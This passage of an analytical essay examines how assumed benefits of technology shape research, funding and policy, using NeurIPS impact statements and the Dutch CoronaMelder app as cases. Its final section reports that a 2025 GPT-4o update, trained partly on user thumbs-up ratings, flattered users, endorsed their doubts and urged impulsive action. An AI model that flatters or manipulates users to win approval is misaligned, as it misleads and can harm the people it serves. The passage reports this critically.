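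The third step is the weakest. Danaher supports it with psychological studies of individuals, including people who idealised their romantic partners and patients with HIV or breast cancer. Those with positive beliefs about what they could achieve tended to do better. A hopeful patient may well take better care of herself, but it does not follow that a hopeful society builds better technology, because hope can also lead people to stop checking whether the technology works. Patients notice quickly when they feel worse, but an education ministry that is hopeful about tablets may take years to discover that something is wrong.

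The philosopher Königs objects to the definition itself. He prefers to define a techno-optimist as someone who thinks technology makes the world better, whether or not the world is then good overall. Danaher had rejected that view partly because the answer depends on which alternative one compares the world to. This dependence may be a defect in a general outlook on life, but it is an advantage when deciding on a project. A school board has to compare the tutor with something, and knowing whether good prevails over evil in the world doesn't help it decide.

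Danaher's subject is technology as a whole, and he considers optimism about particular gadgets a different and less interesting matter. His modest version of optimism therefore cannot support a presumption in favour of any one product. If anything, it counts against one. He thinks a society needs institutions that generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into working technology, but he finds that no existing institution is designed to select good ideas. Markets select what is profitable, democracies what is popular, scientific institutions what other scientists can replicate, and regulators what complies with the rules. The good results of the past depended on this imperfect selection, some of it done by people like Kelsey. A school board that approves software because technology has usually turned out well is no longer doing the selection that helped produce those results.

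## How presumed benefit shapes research, public policy and funding

By the time a school board votes on an AI reading tutor, researchers have published the methods it uses, reviewers have accepted their papers, legislators have decided which rules the vendor must follow, and investors have paid for its engineers. An ethics board may also have approved a classroom trial. All of these people had a chance to ask whether such software helps children, but for most of them, looking for evidence of a benefit was not part of the job. A school board member could still reasonably assume that at least one of them had done it.

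### Social needs in influential research papers

Machine-learning researchers mostly justify their work to one another on technical grounds. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and annotated more than 3,500 sentences. They traced the reasons each paper gave for its project and graded how well those reasons connected it to a need in society:

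| Connection to a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions no need | 68% |
| States a need but does not justify the connection | 17% |
| Gives some justification | 11% |
| Gives a rigorous justification | 4% |

They also looked for discussion of possible harm. One paper discussed it, another mentioned it, and the other 98 did not mention it. Pairs of readers graded 40 of the papers separately, and their agreement on these two questions was substantial (0.60 and 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

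The 68 papers that mention no need are fairly easy to defend. A proof about how quickly an algorithm learns may have uses nobody can foresee, and the paper doesn't claim any. The other 32 are more worrying. Of these, 17 name a social need but do nothing to show that the work would meet it, and only four of the 32 make the connection rigorously. Reviewers accepted the papers anyway, and other researchers cited them heavily.

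The evidence the papers did give was mostly about performance, which 96% of them presented as a merit. Fewer cited the ability to generalise to new data (89%), efficiency (84%) or novelty (77%). This kind of evidence supports the first of the five claims in the school board's proposal, that the system works.

Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these shape the field, so their percentages may not hold for ordinary papers. The newest paper in the sample is from 2019, before chatbots became consumer products. The researchers also argue that the field's values concentrate power, partly because the share of papers with corporate-affiliated authors rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. However, an author's affiliation doesn't determine whether a claim about social benefit is correct.

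These counts also do not show that promising social benefit helps anyone win a grant. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other branches of computing but leaves the link between values and funding sources for future work. In *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), Kou, Calacci and Lin argue that researchers should state their social claims openly and defend them.

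### What US ethics boards leave out

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally supported research on people before it starts. Under federal regulations (45 CFR 46.111), the board must find that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to any benefits they can expect and the importance of the knowledge the research is likely to produce. But when it assesses the risks, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", such as effects on public policy.

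Suppose a university team wants to test an AI reading tutor on 200 seven-year-olds. The ethics board can weigh the importance of finding out whether the tutor works against the recording of the children's voices and the lesson time they will miss. Under federal law, however, it should not count as a risk the possibility that a good result will lead school districts to dismiss reading teachers. The board can therefore count the value of the knowledge but not the harm from using it, which is a small presumption of benefit. The rule is decades older than today's AI and was written with other research in mind.

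There is a respectable case for leaving the long-range effects of research out of ethics review. SACHRP, an advisory committee to the US health department, argued in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that such effects are "speculative and often highly contingent". It gave the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. In the committee's view, an ethics board should consider that the results could directly stigmatise the boys' families. The results might also persuade a government to put such families under surveillance or send the boys to boot camps, but the committee placed this outside the board's remit because it depends on a chain of later decisions. The committee did want boards to protect people who are directly exposed to research without taking part in it, such as the family of someone in a vaccine trial, when the risk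 is more than minimal.

The committee is probably right about the boards. Their members have no special ability to predict legislation, and a board that could stop a study because politicians might misuse the findings would have too much power over what anyone may learn. But if ethics boards shouldn't ask about long-range effects, someone else has to, and the rule doesn't assign the task to anyone. The gap is wider in machine learning because much of the work never reaches an ethics board. As SACHRP acknowledged, research on data that cannot identify individuals does not count as human subjects research, even though its findings can harm a whole group. A team that trains a reading tutor on anonymous recordings may therefore have no ethics review until it brings the software into a classroom.

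### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS tried to fill part of this gap in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings.

About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, as the conference allowed, some with just the words "not applicable". The share was 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers. The average statement was 169 words long. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. An earlier survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues found that the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half had spent less than one.

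To see whether authors emphasised positive impacts, the team counted words related to "positive" and "negative". The positive words appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and the negative words 3.6 times. They call this a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit, such as a method's use in hospitals, without using any of these words. They suspect that some authors confused the requirement with the impact statements in grant applications, which often ask for the benefits. If so, these researchers had learned from their funders to read "impact" as "benefit".

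The requirement does seem to have made researchers write about harm. Some 80% of the statements contained a word related to "negative", whereas only two of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned possible harm. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from a word count and the second from careful reading, and "negative" is often just a technical term in machine learning. Even so, such a large difference is unlikely to be only an artefact. The word count doesn't show whether anyone changed a project because of what they wrote.

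Authors had little reason to do more than the minimum, since the conference set no quality standard for the statements and did not reject papers solely because of them. A separate ethics review did affect which papers were accepted. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

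NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement in 2021 with a checklist, which is still in force. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to consider possible negative impacts. They can discuss these wherever they like, but the discussion counts towards the page limit, so an author with nine pages must choose between a paragraph on harms and another experiment. NeurIPS also still conducts ethics reviews, mainly of papers that the programme committee flags. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes their role as advisory. The programme committee alone decides what to publish, and it rarely rejects papers on ethical grounds, and only for gross violations.

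These arrangements sensibly concentrate on harm, but their requirements about benefit are much weaker. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors who claim a dataset represents everybody should support the claim with concrete evidence or examples. For effects on society, they are asked only to communicate the consequences they know of or anticipate. Someone who writes that a new speech model will help struggling readers has done this without having to provide evidence.

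### Stanford's review before the grant

Stanford University asks about ethical and social consequences earlier, when researchers apply for funding. Applicants for the *2026 Seed Grants* from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, must submit a one-page statement for an Ethics and Society Review. The statement covers the ethical dilemmas and social challenges that could follow from the work, which is very close to what the federal rule leaves out. A panel reads the statement and may ask for more detail. The panel's recommendations are one of seven criteria for choosing the winners.

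The main advantage of having a panel review funding applications, compared with the NeurIPS statement, is that the review happens earlier. Researchers who write about consequences just before a conference deadline have usually finished the project, while applicants can still choose a different dataset or involve teachers in the design. Applicants also have a reason to take the panel seriously, because their funding may depend on it.

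The first of the seven criteria is the likelihood that a project will have a positive impact on "our planet, our nations, our communities" and on people's families and lives. The two-page proposal must cover the problem, the core idea, the technical approach, the team and the budget, among other things, but it doesn't have to include evidence that a benefit is likely, so reviewers have to judge that from the description. This is reasonable for small grants meant to produce first results, since an applicant can't have trial data for a system that doesn't exist yet. But the winning project receives a prestigious grant awarded partly for its "positive impact", and a school board that later sees Stanford's name on a brochure may think the benefit has been shown.

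Stanford HAI expects to make about 25 awards of up to $75,000 each, so the review governs less than $2 million a year.

### How senators repeated the industry's claims

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the themes in 15 hours of recordings, which included testimony from 21 witnesses. Industry witnesses put forward, and senators took up, three prominent beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the national interest.

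Leach observes that senators often repeated claims of benefit without the caveats that witnesses had attached to them. At the first hearing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company was working on tools that might one day help with problems like climate change and curing cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses", giving as examples curing cancer, screening X-rays and developing technology to help stop climate change. His list didn't distinguish software that screened X-rays, which already existed in 2023, from a cure for cancer, which was still a hope.

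AI has since made discoveries in mathematics, so part of Altman's forecast has come true. But it was a forecast when he made it, and a legislator who treats a forecast as an existing use will overestimate what there is to lose from regulation.

The evidence that senators regularly dropped witnesses' qualifications is weak, however. Leach coded the hearings alone and did not count how often qualifications were kept or dropped. The quotations from Altman and Blumenthal come from different hearings, so Blumenthal may not have been repeating Altman. In another of Leach's examples, Senator Dick Durbin kept the qualification when he called AI's "positive potential" enormous and said that drug companies "could" use it to find new treatments. A stronger test would be to list every qualified claim by a witness, find each later repetition, and have two people judge separately whether the qualification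 was still there. For 15 hours of testimony, this might take a few weeks.

Leach also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and counts ten of sixteen as its representatives. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. It places eight solely in the technology industry and gives another five a mixed or former connection to it. Those five include Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, who both spoke at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. Industry was well represented, but "overwhelmingly" depends on counting people like these as industry representatives.

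The largest claim of benefit came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who told the second hearing that AI able to match human abilities in general would have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion. As Leach points out, that is about 222 times the value of the entire US stock market, and Russell did not explain the figure to the senators. Leach argues that belief in such benefits makes any harm seem worth it. Russell is a poor example of that, because expecting enormous benefits can also be a reason to go slowly. He and Yoshua Bengio, another witness, had signed an open letter that year asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.

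None of the senators Leach quotes asks a witness for evidence of a benefit. Leach chose the quotations to illustrate shared beliefs, so the transcripts may well contain challenges that the paper leaves out. Because the senators had called these oversight hearings mainly to discuss risks and rules, it would also be natural for them to accept the benefits without debate.

Sometimes a claimed benefit leads to a request for public money. Leach cites Meredith Whittaker's account of how the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, recommended in March 2020 that the US government fund a national AI research infrastructure to "democratize" access to AI research. Anyone could check that benefit by counting the researchers who gained access, but showing that the public gains from what they do with it would take separate evidence.

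### African governments and "the Only Way"

In April 2025 the Rwandan government hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa, with almost 2,000 delegates. *AI is not Africa's savior* (Okolo, 2025), a commentary for the Brookings Institution think tank, describes a report handed out at a summit session that Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University sponsored. The report called AI "the Only Way" to transform the most important sectors in sub-Saharan Africa.

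This implies that no alternative would work, which is an extreme version of the fourth claim in any proposal, that the technology does better than the alternatives. In health, at least, alternatives have worked. The death rate of children under five in sub-Saharan Africa fell by more than half between 1990 and 2020, with the help of vaccines, mosquito nets and HIV drugs, and AI had almost nothing to do with it. Okolo observes that technology companies have good commercial reasons to make such claims, because African governments are probably the largest market for AI on the continent.

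The governments had their own reasons, which were largely about control and standing. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 member states signed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the time of the summit. The declaration sets goals for making AI development fit African values, priorities and cultures, and Okolo also mentions efforts to turn the continent into a "major AI player". A government that expects foreign AI to arrive whatever it does may want engineers who understand the systems and a say in how companies build them. That could justify spending money even if AI does a mediocre job of improving poor harvests or relieving crowded clinics.

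A government that invests in AI to gain influence still needs evidence that the money is gaining it influence, such as whether local developers are building systems that people use or only reselling foreign ones. Okolo notes that little information has emerged about how governments carried out earlier international declarations on AI or what the funding promised in them achieved.

Okolo also argues that government investment in AI could benefit a country even if the AI disappoints. To do much with AI, a country needs reliable electricity, good telecommunications and an educated workforce, all of which would help farmers and hospitals in any case. That is true, but it is an argument for power lines and schools. A finance ministry that mainly wants these side effects should compare the AI programme with funding the infrastructure and education directly, since building a data centre in the capital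 may not be the fastest way to bring electricity to rural areas. The argument is stronger if an AI programme attracts money that donors or companies would never have given for power lines alone.

Okolo wrote the commentary as a participant in the summit. It shows that people made exaggerated claims there, but one document and a few remarks can't establish how far ministers believed those claims, or whether any minister changed a budget as a result. The commentary discloses that Google, which helped sponsor a session Okolo criticised, is a donor to Brookings.

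### What investors need to know

By far the largest sums are private. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts planned 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at up to about $740 billion, a rate that would match Stanford's whole round of seed grants roughly every 80 seconds.

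A company that commits this much has surely thought hard about whether it will get the money back, so the size of the commitment is real evidence that well-informed people expect customers to pay. It is much weaker evidence of a benefit to society. Suppose that 1,000 school districts each pay $50,000 a year for the reading tutor. The vendor takes in $50 million whether no child reads better or every child learns to read a year early, and an investor who predicted those sales was right either way. Revenue can therefore be far above or far below the benefit, and Nordhaus's work on how little of an invention's value innovators keep suggests that for successful inventions it is usually below.

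Revenue is a better guide to benefit when the person who pays is also the one meant to benefit and can easily tell whether the product works. A programmer who buys a coding assistant with her own money and renews it every month probably does save time. A school district's purchase of an AI tutor is weaker evidence, because the district pays but the pupils are meant to benefit. Russell's $14 quadrillion was a "cash value", though it is easily mistaken for a measure of human welfare. To judge whether it was also that, the senators would have needed to know who would receive the money and what those people would have had otherwise.

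The price of a product doesn't cover all the harm it does to other people, even when its customers are satisfied. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society, note that companies such as Google promote AI as a tool against climate change, and that Google's own emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable energy. AI could still reduce emissions elsewhere. If it helped an airline burn less fuel, for example, the saving would appear in the airline's accounts and not in Google's. But an investor in a data centre doesn't need to know either Google's emissions or the airline's savings, because neither has much effect on whether customers will pay.

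Schön and colleagues propose requiring an assessment before a company releases a model, deploys AI on a large scale or expands major infrastructure. The assessment would weigh the social benefits against the harms to the environment and to the people affected, so the company would have to say what the benefits were and who would receive them. Their report draws on a literature review and six interviews and, as they acknowledge, concentrates on risks, so it gives regulators more guidance on which harms to count than on how to measure benefits. Such an assessment could easily end up comparing careful estimates of water and electricity use with a company's promotional claims about benefits.

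### Does AI funding displace other remedies?

The most serious objection to spending on AI is that it takes money from remedies that would work better. Okolo warns that excitement about AI should not distract governments from basic development, and Morozov feared that support for harder reforms would fade once administrators had a technical option. Both warnings are plausible, but neither writer cites a clinic or teacher-training programme that lost its budget to AI.

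To show that AI funding displaces other spending, a researcher would need to know what the funder would have done without AI. A drop in other budgets isn't enough, since falling tax revenue may lead a government to cut teacher training in the same year that it buys software. The best evidence would come from comparing similar districts or ministries, only some of which were offered AI funding, using records of what each spent on everything else before and after the offer. Without evidence of this kind, the claim of displacement is a hypothesis, as is the claim that the AI will help.

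How likely AI spending is to displace spending on other remedies depends on whose money it is. If Microsoft built fewer data centres, it would probably put the money into other products or return it to shareholders, and very little would go to primary schools. The Stanford grants are for work on AI, so a proposal to hire reading tutors would not have been eligible. Displacement is more likely where a single decision-maker, such as a health minister or a school district, divides a fixed budget among very different remedies. Private spending on AI can also compete with other uses for electricity. Schön and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023. Where the grid is already short of power, a new data centre may well delay somebody else's connection, though a global forecast can't show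 where that has happened.

AI might also attract funding that a problem would not otherwise receive. Weinberg thought that a neat technical fix made people take a problem more seriously, and a foundation that has never paid for reading lessons may pay for an AI reading tutor. In that case, schools get any benefit the software provides without losing funding for older remedies.

Leach retells the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of a similar dispute that went to court, over the mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine in the 1950s, and large farms used it to pick tomatoes quickly with few workers. By one estimate, the tomato industry lost 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that, it argued, benefited a few private interests at the expense of everyone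 else in rural California. Many people dismissed the critics as "antitechnology". The job losses are good evidence that a publicly funded invention can hurt a large group of people while making others richer. They don't show that the university gave up something better to build it, because that would require knowing what else its engineers might have worked on.

The tradeoff is easier to assess in a single school district. If the budget is fixed, spending $50,000 on an AI tutor means giving up something else, such as a part-time human tutor. The children are worse off only if the human tutor would have taught them more, and a district could find that out by trying both.

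## How projects are approved and products designed around a chosen technology

A school district that has bought an AI reading tutor will probably have to report on it within a year. If the children read no better than before, the report's writer can still mention that they completed 40,000 practice sessions, or that the software corrects mistakes sooner than a teacher with 25 pupils can. Both statements may be true, but the district bought the tutor to produce better readers, and the writer has given it a new purpose based on what it turned out to do.

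The Dutch government similarly changed its purpose in 2020 with an app for tracing coronavirus infections, and left unusually complete records. Software companies can also change their purpose in a similar way when they judge a product by what is easy to count.

### The Dutch contact-tracing app

In spring 2020 the Netherlands traced infections by telephone. Staff of 25 regional public health services (GGDs) called each person who tested positive, asked whom they had met, and called those people too. There were far too few tracers, and the government saw the shortage as one of the main obstacles to lifting the lockdown. On 6 April its outbreak advisers urged it to find out quickly whether mobile apps could reduce the tracers' workload. The next day the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced that the country needed such apps.

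In *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, Siffels and Sharon (2024) traced the stated purpose of the Dutch contact-tracing app through policy documents, press conferences and parliamentary debates from April to December 2020. They argue that officials kept the solution and changed the problem to fit it, which is what Morozov meant by solutionism.

| Period in 2020 | Problem the app was meant to solve | How officials would judge it |
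|---|---|---|
| Early April | Tracers are overburdened and need support | 60% of the population uses it |
| Late April | Tracers are overburdened; they also miss contacts, warn people too slowly and can't show how the virus spreads | No settled measure |
| May to October | Tracing by phone is too slow and misses contacts | Wait and see how effective it is |
| October to December | The same | Whether it reaches people before a tracer does |

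In early April, De Jonge told parliament that an app had to support the normal work of the GGDs. The target of 60% adoption came from early modelling studies. *Characterizing the role of human behavior in the effectiveness of contact-tracing applications* describes it as the generally accepted level for controlling the epidemic at a time when nobody had evidence from real use. De Jonge said the country would have to try to reach it, and officials thought an app with that many users could take over some of the tracers' work.

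The app's purpose began to change on the weekend of 18 April, when the ministry held a public "appathon" to test prototypes. The ministry had received about 750 proposals, 176 of them for contact tracing, according to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's *Evaluatie Ontwikkelproces CoronaMelder* (2022), a review by the body that advises the Dutch government on its computing projects. Seven companies demonstrated their apps. The moderator asked the director of the GGD what an app could do that tracers couldn't. The director answered that it could warn people immediately and reach people whom a patient couldn't name, such as a fellow diner in a restaurant. Both functions would be useful, but neither would reduce tracers' workload. None of the seven apps met all the requirements, and on 21 April the ministry decided to build its own.

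The app had been meant to help contact tracers, but by 19 May the ministry's list of requirements described an app "in addition to" contact tracing and specified that it should not harm the existing work of the GGDs.

An expert committee objected that the requirements seemed to lead to one particular app, and advised the ministry to specify the app's purpose and what would count as success or failure. De Jonge replied in June that the purpose was to quickly warn contacts whom infected people don't remember. He expected some effect even if few people used the app. The committee adopted this purpose in its next report, on 3 July, and the earlier purpose was no longer discussed. In September De Jonge declined to set a target for uptake and told parliament, "I think we just have to start working with it". The app, called CoronaMelder, became available nationwide on 10 October.

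### What the 99.8% measured

By November, 22.5% of the population had downloaded the app, more than in most European countries but far below 60%. In a report to parliament, De Jonge instead emphasised that 99.8% of the people who had received an alert had not yet had a call from a tracer, which suggested that the app was faster than the tracers.

That is how Siffels and Sharon describe the figure in their text, but the ministry's letter, which they quote in a note, covers only people who requested a test and said at the time that the app had alerted them. It leaves out everyone who ignored the alert, and this was a large group. Ebbers, Hooft and colleagues (2021) reported in the official evaluation, *Evaluatie CoronaMelder*, that 41% of those who received an alert requested a test. They treat this as a minimum, because people without symptoms could not get a test before December 2020.

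The figure has a worse defect as a measure of speed, because it rises whenever the tracers slow down. If every tracer in the country had stopped work in November, it would have reached 100%. So the shortage of tracers that the app was originally meant to relieve made the app look better. The figure can also count false alarms as successes. Bluetooth signals sometimes pass through walls, and a technical experiment could not rule out that the app alerted people who had only been on the other side of one. Tracers would not have phoned these people, so any who requested a test counted as people the app had reached first.

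The app also depended on contact tracers, although it was supposed to work faster than they did. Van Gend, van 't Klooster and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Dutch COVID-19 Notification App* that an infected user normally had to wait for a call from the health service and read out a code before the app could warn anyone. Users could not trigger warnings themselves until autumn 2021.

A better measure of speed is how soon people got tested after meeting an infected person. Ter Haar, Bosdriesz and colleagues (2023), in *The epidemiological impact of digital and manual contact tracing*, compared this in three sets of Dutch data. They found almost no difference, with averages of 4.2 to 5.2 days for people alerted by the app and 4.5 to 5.1 days for people called by a tracer. However, until February 2021 the official advice was to get tested on the fifth day, which would have hidden part of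 any head start the app gave. By the end of May 2021 the ministry's own measure had fallen from 99.8% to 77%.

### How Apple and Google narrowed the choice

Part of the change in purpose came from outside the Netherlands. In spring 2020 Apple and Google, whose operating systems run nearly all smartphones, offered governments a shared interface for contact-tracing apps. Phones that use it exchange anonymous codes over Bluetooth and store the codes they receive. When a user tests positive and agrees to warn others, the app publishes her codes and every other phone checks whether it has stored any of them, so nobody holds a central list of who met whom. The two companies allowed only apps that worked this way.

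This ruled out two of the four purposes under consideration in late April. Epidemiologists can't see where infections cluster unless somebody collects the data in one place, and an app that doesn't identify a user's contacts can't pass their names to a tracer. The interface could still warn people quickly and warn strangers, and those became the official purposes.

The ministry had good reasons to accept the companies' terms. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing reports that the ministry chose the interface partly so that the app would work on iPhones and partly because it met some of the privacy and security requirements. A central record of who had met whom would have been a powerful tool for surveillance. But when the companies announced their rule, Germany, Norway, England and France had already chosen centralised designs, and other countries were still debating the matter. Siffels and Sharon object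 less to the outcome than to two companies deciding it.

### Three harms, and the evidence for them

Siffels and Sharon name three harms that can follow when a government starts from a technology rather than a problem. The first is harm to democratic decision-making. They argue that good policy requires people to debate what the problem is and weigh several remedies, but here the government chose the remedy first. In an open letter on 13 April, 61 scholars had asked the government to say which problems it wanted to solve and to stay open to having no app. The announcement had surprised even the directors of the GGDs.

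But parliament did discuss the app at length. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing counted 12 letters to parliament with 41 attachments, and 11 debates, between 15 April and 8 October. Both chambers then had to approve a law before the national launch, so they could have stopped it. It is more convincing to say that the discussion was mostly about what kind of app to have. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's own review, for example, was largely positive about the development process and praised its openness and the team's expertise, but its remit excluded the costs, whether the app was a good idea and whether there were better alternatives.

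The second harm is that technology companies gain influence over public policy. Siffels and Sharon argue that the Dutch government came to depend on Apple and Google only because it had already decided that it needed an app. This seems right, at least in this case, because a government that had hired more contact tracers instead would not have needed either company's permission.

Siffels and Sharon call the third harm an "orphan problem", the original problem that nobody is working on any more. The tracers were still overburdened in October 2020, when the GGDs' idea for a second app came before parliament. Infected people would use it to send in details of their contacts, saving tracers some work. The second app came out nine months after CoronaMelder and attracted little attention. Siffels and Sharon think the first app had used up the available energy and interest. That is plausible, but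 they also mention that the second app raised harder privacy questions, and that years of budget cuts had left the GGDs short of staff, which no app could have fixed. Nobody knows whether help would have reached the tracers sooner without CoronaMelder.

### When changing the purpose is reasonable

People often learn what a tool is good for by trying it, and a government that discovers a better use for an app should adopt it. Siffels and Sharon accept that people always construct problems to some extent, and that officials often choose goals and methods together. They reply that here the influence ran only from the app to the problem.

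Contact tracing was already slow and incomplete before the app came along, and the claim that these "were not problems that needed solving" goes too far. People with COVID-19 can infect others before they have any symptoms, so a warning that arrives two days late may be useless. Epidemiologists proposed apps for that reason early in the pandemic. Tracing by phone also had a real gap, because infected people could not name a stranger they had been near in a restaurant.

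The change was also less clear-cut than the table suggests. According to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, the ministry's original call for proposals on 11 April already asked for apps that would work in addition to the GGDs' tracing. In 2022, Van Gend and colleagues still put relief for the health service first among the app's aims. Officials seem to have had several purposes in mind from the start, and to have talked most about whichever the app could meet.

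The ministry did consider evaluation. Ministerie van VWS's *Evaluatie CoronaMelder* (2020), an internal memo from August, mentions a set of indicators for measuring the app's effectiveness and testing criteria for success and failure. But an indicator only establishes what to count, not how much would be enough, and a month later De Jonge declined to give a number for that.

The government mainly failed to compare the app with alternatives. If the problem was now that warnings arrived too late, faster test results might have done more than an app. Similarly, a district may discover that the reading tutor is useless for teaching comprehension but very good at spotting children who need glasses. The district shouldn't ignore that, but it should then compare the tutor with an eye test, and somebody should still be working on comprehension.

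### Whether the apps prevented infections

CoronaMelder seems to have done a little good, even though the case for it was badly argued. *The CoronaMelder app* (2021), a modelling study by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, covers December 2020 to March 2021. In those four months 7,514 people tested positive after an alert, and RIVM estimated that this prevented about 15,000 infections. Testing, phone tracing and the app together lowered R, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 12.7%. Ebbers and colleagues attribute 6.0 percentage points of this to testing, 6.4 to phone tracing and 0.3 to the app, and call the app's added value "small but noticeable".

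Low uptake explains much of this, because an alert requires both people to have the app. If users mix at random with everyone else, 60% uptake covers 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of meetings. RIVM put actual use at 16%, which covers less than 3% of meetings. De Jonge was right that the app could have some effect below 60% uptake, but he was giving up most of the benefit.

*Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*, a review of apps in several countries, identifies six points of failure. Both people must have the app, it must detect their meeting, the infected person must get a prompt diagnosis, the alert must go out, and the person who receives it must change their behavior. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all six succeed 26% of the time (0.8⁶). In the Netherlands, only 45% of people who received an alert stayed at home.

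The ministry spent €13.3 million up to the launch and set aside another €9.7 million for the period to the end of 2021. Dividing the total by 15,000 infections gives about €1,500 for each one prevented, or less if the app kept preventing infections after March. That may well have been worthwhile in a pandemic. Judging whether it was the best use of €23 million would require an estimate of how many infections the same sum would have prevented if spent on contact tracers' wages.

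The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in England and Wales in September 2020, used the same Apple and Google interface with much better results. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that in its first year the app's alerts averted about 1 million cases (plausible range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000).

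Nobody can count infections that didn't happen, so the researchers multiplied five quantities for each day:

1. the number of people who received an alert;
2. the share of them who were infected;
3. the part of their infectious period that remained before they would have found out in some other way;
4. how far they reduced their risky contacts because of the alert;
5. the number of later cases that each of them would otherwise have started.

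Suppose the app alerts 1,000 people and 6% of them are infected, about the rate the researchers estimated for late 2020. For the same period, they assumed that alerted people cut their risky contacts by 60%. Suppose also that half of the infectious period remains and that each infected person would otherwise have started a chain of eight cases. These last two figures are invented for this example. The alerts then avert 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 8 = 144 cases. The study's total, about 1 million cases averted by 7 million alerts, works out at 143 per 1,000. With a chain of four cases, the example would give 72.

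The data for some of these quantities were poor. Kendall and colleagues had little information on how people behaved after an alert, so they tried values between 38% and 82% for the reduction in risky contacts during the first eight months, and between 20% and 60% after that. At least one of the eight researchers worked for the agency that ran the app. But they made several cautious choices. They counted only infections that people reported through the app, and did not attribute to the app anything people did after they had another reason to suspect they were infected.

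An earlier study of the app's first three months used modelling to estimate that the app had reduced cases by 13%. As a partial check, a statistical comparison of areas with higher and lower uptake gave an estimate of 24%. That figure may be too high, because areas where many people install a health app may differ in other ways, but both methods found a substantial effect.

The British estimate is roughly six times the Dutch one per head per year. Higher uptake accounts for perhaps a factor of two. The rest could come from differences in the epidemics, the models or the way infected users sent out their warnings. A government therefore can't assume its own app would do as well as the British estimate suggests.

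The British estimate counts only lives saved, so it also leaves out the burden on people who stayed at home although they weren't infected. In late 2020, only 5% to 7% of people who received an alert later reported a positive test. So many alerts went out in June and July 2021 that newspapers called it a "pingdemic". Saving thousands of lives could easily justify that much inconvenience.

The three harms Siffels and Sharon describe could occur even if an app worked perfectly, so this evidence doesn't refute their argument. It does show that a shifting purpose is poor evidence that a technology is useless. The British app even helped with a version of the original Dutch problem. When infections surged, tracers in England reached fewer contacts per case, while the app could handle any number. It warned people the tracers had no time to call, though it didn't make the tracers' work easier.

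### A chatbot update that users liked

Governments usually change a project's purpose in documents that others can read, but in a software company the purpose can shift through what the company measures, without anyone having to announce it. A company may want its chatbot to help people, but it can't directly observe whether a conversation has improved someone's life, so it uses a proxy measure, an easily counted quantity such as user ratings that stands in for the benefit.

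On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what went wrong, the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them.

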